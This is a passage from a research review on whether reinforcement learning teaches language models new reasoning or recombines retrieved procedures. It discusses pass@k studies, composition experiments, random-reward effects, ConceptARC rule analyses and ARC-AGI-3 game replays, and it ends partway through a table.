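In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and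 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result matters more because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues also used another language model to judge the chains. It checked each chain several times, and they inspected some of its decisions by hand, but a model's judgement of long proofs is still a weak point.

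Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and read the chains that led to right answers on the hardest AIME problems the models solved. The base model had at least one correct chain for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. So few problems can't overturn Wen and colleagues' comparison. The base models also caught up in programming, and those results are harder to dismiss because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

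Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning under certain conditions. Let p be the share of chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain gives the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, the average advantage of the sound chains is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If 10% of chains are sound, and sound chains give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, sound chains have an average advantage of 1.87 and unsound ones −0.21. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour chains whose content does useful work, unlike training on irrelevant maze solutions.

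In the same example, however, half of the right answers come from unsound chains, and each of those gets full reinforcement. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated DAPO's training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed. The theorem also covers only the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

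Longer training may produce gains that Yue and colleagues didn't see. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL*, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, found new reasoning patterns after training, although pass@k also showed some loss of capacity. Its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and ended before the models had time to explore. The group that trained AceReason-Nemotron reported that pass@k improved at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. So the crossing is common but doesn't always occur.

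### Learning to combine known skills

To show that a model has learned a new combination, researchers need to know what it could do beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made sure they knew this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose f moves the first letter to the end and g replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Then f turns "cab" into "abc", and g turns that into "bcd". The researchers first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them and tested the model on pairs it had not practised.

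The model learned to carry out the new pairs of functions and could also handle combinations of more than two. This ability transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them.

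These results are difficult to explain as retrieval of whole solutions, because the model was not trained on the combinations it solved. They fit Chollet's idea of recombination better. But the question in this task gives the functions and their order, so the model has to run a new program, whereas in an ARC puzzle it would have to work out the program from examples. Yuan and colleagues therefore show that reinforcement learning can improve the interpreter, which is only one part of program search.

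The same limitation applies to *Composition-RL* (2026), which used ordinary mathematics problems and larger models. It joined problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. It trained models on pairs of problems, tested them on chains of three, and compared them with models trained on single problems.

| Parameters | Accuracy on chains of three, trained on single problems | Accuracy on chains of three, trained with pairs |
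|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models evidently learned to carry a result from one problem to the next over longer chains than those they were trained on. Again, they did not have to choose which problems to combine.

In Countdown, a model has to choose how to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. For example, (7 × 3) + (5 − 2) has two branches of equal size, while 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)) has a single number on the left and the rest of the calculation on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen. This is better evidence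 for program search than success at calculating a given expression, because the model also had to find the expression.

The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with right-heavy trees, possibly because writing such an expression from left to right requires committing to the first number before working out the rest. A search program that tried every tree wouldn't have this difficulty. The models had apparently learned reusable parts and some ways to combine them, but not a procedure that worked equally well for every structure.

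### What the model has to know first

Models seem to need practice at combining skills, since practising them separately is usually not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills separately, but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably produce the combination. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' experiment on single functions.

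*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. It tested models on chains of algebra problems in which each part used the previous answer. If a model had seen two-part examples in supervised training, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, although the model could do every part separately. The paper describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning.

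Differences in difficulty could explain at least part of this. Yuan and colleagues let models practise on combinations of two, where early successes are more likely than on chains of three to five. If a model never gets a longer chain right, every reward is zero and GRPO can't begin to improve it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found this kind of failure on combinations of four string functions, where direct reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3% after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On a version whose functions never changed the length of the string, accuracy rose from about 48% after the warm-up to 61% after reinforcement learning.

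In the most carefully controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The base model learned from problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to easier or harder problems and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step was correct so that lucky answers could not affect the comparison.

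On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, produced real gains and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's accuracy was close to zero. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce these gains.

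Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides got different results because their tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. Yue and colleagues tested mostly familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, which left little room at large k, while Yuan and colleagues used invented functions, which left a lot. The explanation fits both sets of results, but it doesn't show that Yue and colleagues' models would have learned new procedures from harder training problems.

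The base model also needs some experience of a subject for reinforcement learning to build on, though a small amount can be enough. Zhang and colleagues set problems with the same logical structure in different surroundings, such as a zoo or a school. When examples from the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the base model's training data, the gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to that setting. At 1% they did, even to problems with 20 operations, although the base model had seen only two-operation examples there.

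So far, these experiments show models combining known methods in new ways, not inventing methods. *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model could combine simulation skills in one program, but its scores stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. The paper suggests that combining code was easier than combining mathematical ideas because the model could merge existing modules without devising a new line of reasoning. These failures to invent methods are not evidence against recombination in Chollet's sense, which requires only new arrangements of known operations.

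### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when their rewards don't depend on their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

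A random reward contains no information about which chain was right, so whatever improved the model's score must already have been in the base model. One proposed explanation is that training brought out Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Random rewards should push any chain up about as often as down, but the clipping rule can favour increases for tokens that are already probable. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit is a 20% increase, which a token already at 90% can't reach. Only the lower limit affects such a token, by restricting how far its probability falls. The model may therefore become more likely to write what it already tends to write.

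Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gain from random rewards and found a similar gain from rewarding wrong answers. It also found that Qwen's base model did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, so part of the apparent improvement could come from the model adapting to the prompt format.

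Contamination may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems were absent from Qwen's listed training sources, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* offers a third explanation, the strength of the model, because the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that model strength can't be the whole explanation either, even if random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes better chains. Two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from after some further training, had different outcomes when trained on the same chains with the same random rewards, so the result depended on what each version had already learned as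 well as on the quality of the chains.

These results support the retrieval account for some models and benchmarks, since random rewards can't guide a search. They also make benchmark gains on Qwen models less convincing as evidence of new reasoning. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5, as did Wen and colleagues, though the latter used the 2025 AIME, which reduces the risk that the model had memorised the answers. Random rewards can't easily explain what Yuan and colleagues found, because their models learned invented functions that no public benchmark contained.

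### From small models to the largest

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and Wen and colleagues note that most published studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters. The same method can work much better on a stronger base model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size that learned from R1's chains reached 72.6%, so a model that size can do better. Wen and colleagues suggest that a smaller base model initially produces too few sound chains for reinforcement learning to select. R1-Zero, which has a much larger base model, reached 77.9% without learning from R1's chains.

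The amount and kind of training differ as well. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero was trained for more than 8,000, although a step may not involve the same amount of work in both. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would surpass its base model. They also suggested that models might learn more from extended interaction with an environment than from single questions.

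A larger base model could make the crossing more likely on standard tests, because it can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. But developers can also give it harder problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within several, then choosing again as it improves. After each round, the model would be able to solve some problems that it previously couldn't, and the next round could train on them. A comparison after a single round can't measure this cumulative gain.

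Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's reasoning models with their base models, because the companies don't release the base models. But DeepSeek has published the weights of both DeepSeek-V3 Base and R1-Zero. Researchers could run both many times on programming problems written after the models were trained, and check the solutions with thorough tests, which would largely rule out memorised answers and lucky guesses. If R1-Zero solved problems that the base model never solved in thousands of attempts, the limit that Yue and colleagues found in smaller models would not hold at that scale.

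## Controlled tests of recombination against retrieval

Reinforcement learning taught the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment to combine functions they already knew. If large reasoning models do the same, their accuracy should depend mainly on whether they know the operations a task requires, not on whether they have seen a similar task. Researchers have tested this by changing the surface details of familiar problems, by training models from scratch on data they fully control, and by checking whether models used the right rule to reach a correct answer.

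### Familiar problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used public set of grade-school word problems, so a model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple therefore built *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turns 100 of them into templates. *LPDS* (2026) explains that each template keeps the steps of the solution but treats the names and numbers as variables. For example, "Maria bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30" would become "N bakes x trays of y rolls and sells z", and the number of rolls left is always xy − z. A model that works out the answer should do about equally well with any reasonable numbers, while one that remembers the original should do worse when the numbers change.

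Many models did worse on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models of the time lacked genuine reasoning. Adding a single clause to a problem cut accuracy by as much as 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still treats the drop on the new versions as evidence of memorisation.

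However, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a significant drop in only eight of the 20 models it re-evaluated. Larger numbers in the new versions seem to explain part of the drop, and the paper argues that arithmetic mistakes are not failures of reasoning. On the program account, they would be errors by the interpreter. But large numbers are also rarer in training text, so a model that relied on retrieval might also do worse on them.

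Other 2026 results show little effect from such changes. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, accuracy with a chain of thought fell by only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model wrote a Python program and a computer did the arithmetic, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which was not a significant difference. *Measuring Stability* made graded changes to the same 100 problems. Rewording and new formats mostly had little effect on the stronger models, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. Strong models therefore probably don't solve these problems by recalling particular answers. They could still be recalling the method, because xy − z is the same in every version.

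Reasoning models have had more trouble with problems similar to Chollet's riddle about Alice's brother than with the riddle itself. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested six versions of a problem about Alice's friends, all with the same structure. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought did much better on some versions than on others. Still, reasoning models with 32 billion parameters clearly outperformed the largest conventional language models on the Alice problems, so the weakness Chollet described in 2024 had shrunk but not disappeared.

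Replacing familiar symbols with arbitrary ones is a stricter test. ARC puzzles normally represent colours as digits, but a system that searches for the rule should do almost as well with punctuation marks. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute replaced 0 with "!", 1 with "?" and so on in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

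| Puzzles | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On average, the model lost about 18% of its successes on the first set and a third on the second. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, think training on ARC puzzles made the model too dependent on the digits. Like o1-preview on the renamed Blocksworld problems, though, the model kept most of its successes.

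Dependence on familiar symbols also varies between models of similar ability. In *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.0% and 40.9% of the abstract puzzles overall. Remapping the symbols lowered GPT-5's score by 17.7 percentage points and Gemini's by only 4.6. These figures don't show whether a model failed to find the rule or found it but made mistakes writing out a grid of unusual symbols.

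### Strings of letters and a missing combination

Researchers can be certain what a model has seen if they train it only on their own data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this with strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters on worked solutions that applied two operations in a row.

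They made no mistakes on the combinations they had practised, but almost never got both the working and the answer right on new ones.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |

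Suppose a model has to replace the letters of ABCD twice, which it has never practised. The first replacement gives NOPQ and the second gives ABCD again. The model writes NOPQ correctly, but then moves the first letter to the end, as in the most similar problem it knows, and answers OPQN. In the last row of the table, the two operations give the same result in either order, so the model gets the right answer even though it follows the order it has practised and its working is wrong.

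This is how a system that relies on approximate retrieval should fail, but the training data also gave the model in this example little reason to learn that any operation can follow any other. Two operations allow only four pairs, and the model had never seen a replacement follow a replacement. The rule "After replacing the letters, move the first one" fitted every relevant example in its training data. A small amount of extra training corrected the problem. The models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 examples. So few examples can't cover all the possible strings, which suggests the models were reusing what they had already learned about the operations.

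Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Stray tokens in the question also reduced accuracy, especially when they appeared among the letters and operation names. That result is less informative, because any solver would struggle if noise replaced the name of the operation it had to perform.

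*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar problem with length and complexity in much larger models, including o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models failed at simple, tedious tasks once the researchers made the tasks complex enough. As with Apple's puzzles, though, execution errors could explain these failures just as well as retrieval.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues support their account with a theorem that limits a model's expected error on new problems:

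R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R_train is the average error on n training problems, B is the largest possible error on one problem, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when the two don't overlap. The limit rises with Δ, as one would expect if models depended on similarity to their training data. But when a combination never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so the theorem then allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure. Even a program that followed the rules perfectly would satisfy it, so the case for retrieval depends on the experiments.

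One objection is that results from small models trained to imitate worked solutions may not apply to reasoning models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues partly answer this by showing that models of all the sizes they trained behaved similarly, and that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed the same trends after fine-tuning on the letter problems. But none of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which made the difference in Yuan and colleagues' similar experiment. The failures in the *Mirage* study therefore probably come more from learning by imitation than from chains of thought in general.

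### Right grids from the wrong rules

A model can also solve an unfamiliar puzzle with a rule that works only by coincidence. Beger and colleagues looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 test grids that are simpler than ARC's and cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the output grid and the rule in words, and compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

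The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but uses something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the demonstrations and gave the right test grid, but it would fail on a similar puzzle with different colours.

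One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the group discussed the doubtful cases. When four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The table gives results for puzzles presented as text, with medium reasoning effort and Python available. The last four columns show shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear rule |
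|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's, or 9% excluding rules the researchers could not classify. If all the unclassified rules were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that seems unlikely. The conditions also differed, since people saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits and could exploit accidental patterns in them. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if given digits.

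Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that to trust these models, people need right answers for the right reasons. But an unintended rule is better evidence against humanlike abstraction than against program search, because a program synthesizer would also accept any rule that fits the demonstrations, like the half turn in the mirror puzzle when there was only one demonstration. Of o3's wrong grids, 52% came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration, as one would expect from a search that found a program too early.

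Some of these rules look like programs. For a puzzle about extracting a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that removed the background colour, found the shortest repeating unit in each row and then did the same with the list of rows. Beger and colleagues suggest that models search for complicated descriptions like this when simpler ones don't fit. If so, the models' learned guidance lacks the human sense of which rules are natural. The 6% of o3's correct grids that came with incorrect rules are harder to explain this way, because testing those rules on the demonstrations should have eliminated them.

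These conclusions assume that the stated rule reflects how the model reached its answer. The rule was part of the model's final output, not its private chain of thought. Over 90% of the grids, including wrong ones, matched their stated rules, but a model could have found the grid first and then described it. On a subset of 48 test grids, each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only a little over half the time. That variation doesn't look like recall of one fixed rule for each puzzle, although random sampling could make recall vary too.

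Asking for the rule also helps separate finding a program from running it. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often misread the images or the size of the grid. Grid accuracy can therefore understate a model's ability to find rules as well as overstate it.

These models date from 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Those two percentages would be the same if, on each puzzle, it had either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or got every grid wrong. The gap may come from rules that worked on only a few of the grids,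 or from mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that applies the right rule correctly 90% of the time gets all ten grids right only 35% of the time.

More demonstrations can rule out many shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues also trained an 18-million-parameter network from scratch on the demonstrations. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. This improvement shows that inconsistent answers can result from too little evidence about the rule, as well as from an inability to represent it. The network's results can't be compared fairly with Qwen's, because Qwen had only three demonstrations and no training on the puzzles.

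Another way to expose a shortcut is to have the model use its rule for a different task. *PotARCin* (2026), a benchmark by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, tests each rule in five ways and includes pairs of grids that almost follow it. A model that produced the right output without grasping the rule should have trouble with some of the other tests.

### What a model retrieves

All these tests use a model's answers to infer what it has stored. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the training data directly. They sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the documents that most influenced its responses to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

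The obvious method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changed, but doing this 5 million times is impossible. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f is the log-probability of the model's response, L is the model's prediction error on document x, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The result estimates how the log-probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training. Calculating H exactly isn't feasible for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it.

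For factual questions, the answer was often in the 500 most influential documents. This was true of 55% of the questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The influential documents usually showed how to solve that kind of problem instead. One task was to find the slope of the line through two points, such as (1, 2) and (3, 8). The slope is the change in y divided by the change in x:

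(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) = (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3.

Documents containing this formula or code for it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent from questions that looked similar but required no calculation.

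The sample contained only a small part of the training data, so documents with the answers could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but had little influence. The study covers only simple mathematics, and neither model was a reasoning model. Ruis and colleagues claim only that language models can reason by drawing on procedures from many documents, not that they never retrieve answers.

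A more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, also seems to store operations that it can use in different puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues recorded its activations after it had read the demonstrations for ConceptARC-style puzzles. They compared a reference puzzle with one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different operation. In one of the later layers, the activations for the puzzle with the same operation were closer to the reference 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed, so it isn't known whether the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

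### When a stored procedure is a program

Calculating a slope with a remembered formula is both retrieval and program execution: the formula comes from the training data, and it takes inputs and gives the right answer for pairs of points the model has never seen. Chollet's account of language models as stores of vector programs describes this case well, but Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval can include it too. Changing the names or numbers in a problem can't distinguish the two accounts, because a stored procedure works with any names and numbers as long as the model recognises that it applies.

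The recombination and retrieval accounts should make different predictions when a task needs an arrangement of procedures that the model has not stored. Suppose the question gives the two points only as the solutions of two pairs of equations. The model has to solve the equations, keep the results and put them into the slope formula. If it has learned each procedure but never used them together, a right answer requires recombination, but not necessarily much search, because the question makes the order of the steps fairly obvious.

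Even on a grid puzzle, where the question gives no hint of the steps, the model could retrieve a search method from memory. It might have learned from human writing, or from reinforcement learning, to list the objects in a grid, guess a rule, test it on each demonstration and guess again if it fails. The rule it found this way could still be new. Kambhampati could call this retrieval because of the method, and Chollet could call it program search because of the rule. Both would be correct, because they would be describing different levels of the same process.

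## How models handle unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

A model that solves a grid puzzle may have seen a very similar one in training. That is less likely with a game that ARC Prize has never published, and a model can't have seen the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody had solved. Researchers can replay the games and see how a model forms a theory and acts on it. A solution to a mathematical problem shows what a model can produce, but very little of how the model reached it.

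### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games, 110 of which ARC Prize keeps private. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. ARC Prize included only games that at least two people had completed without having seen them before.

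A theory of such a game works like a program that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid. The player can test it on every grid seen so far, much as a program synthesizer tests a rule on the demonstrations. But the player has to collect its demonstrations by acting, and a good player chooses actions for which rival theories predict different grids.

The scoring discourages trial and error. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%, at which point ARC Prize ends the attempt. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can try out many theories in its chain of thought without losing points.

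### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but couldn't work out how the game worked. In one game, the player reproduces a pattern by turning a bucket the right way and dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero.

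The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing things that matter only in Breakout.

Sometimes a model won a level with a false theory of the game. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

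Approximate retrieval would predict the confusion with Breakout, because the model chose the nearest familiar pattern and acted on it. The bucket game fits too, since Opus had both operations but could not combine them. The false theory in ka59 is less clear. It was consistent with winning the first level, so a program synthesizer could have accepted it too, but would have dropped it when the second level contradicted it. Opus kept its candidate program, which is a failure of evaluation.

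In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. ARC Prize describes Opus as compressing its observations into the wrong theory and GPT-5.5 as failing to compress its own at all. Both models produced hypotheses, so this was a kind of search, but they selected among those hypotheses very poorly.

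The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because the model did not return its reasoning in the standard tests. ARC Prize therefore ran it again in a mode that prompted it to explain how it understood the game. Those explanations may differ from the reasoning behind its official score.

### A harness that discarded the reasoning

A harness is the software that shows a model each new grid, keeps a record of the game and carries out the model's moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit allows only about 40 full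 grids.

OpenAI kept the reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's average human tester would have scored 48%.

GPT-5.5 may therefore have kept asking what kind of game it was playing because it lost its reasoning after each move, rather than because it could not form theories. However, OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.5 or Opus, so it is uncertain how many of the failures in the replays the harness caused.

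The result also suggests that models use the reasoning they have already written. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out its theory again from the record of moves, which it did at great length and with worse results. But OpenAI changed two settings together and gave no separate scores, so some of the gain may have come from having access to more of the game's history.

François Chollet accepted the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark because they can contain part of the solution, but considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them.

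### Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

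Astra's notes show more about how it played than the scores do. In one game it had to adjust several coloured mechanisms, and it wrote this plan:

> extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

The 8 and the 10 are colour codes. Astra planned to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, shorten the colour-10 one back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Elsewhere it kept a list of controls and their coordinates so it could look up where to click for an operation.

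This looks much more like a program than an ordinary chain of thought does. It has named operations with arguments, a fixed order and a table for carrying them out. Astra made up the notation for the game, so it is not quite natural language, though ARC Prize calls it shorthand rather than a full programming language. In the Standard harness, the private reasoning behind such notes is gone by the next move, so Astra has good reason to rely on them. An experimenter could check whether Astra follows a saved note by swapping two coordinates in it and seeing whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place.

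Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found the notes vindicating. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra builds such models but says nobody knows how robustly it does so, which he calls "THE key question". A list of mechanism lengths can be perfect in a game with a few moving parts and fail in one with hundreds. He also complains that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, and he calls his own assessment very tentative.

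### Playing without reasoning

OpenAI lets users choose how much a model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize tested Astra at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
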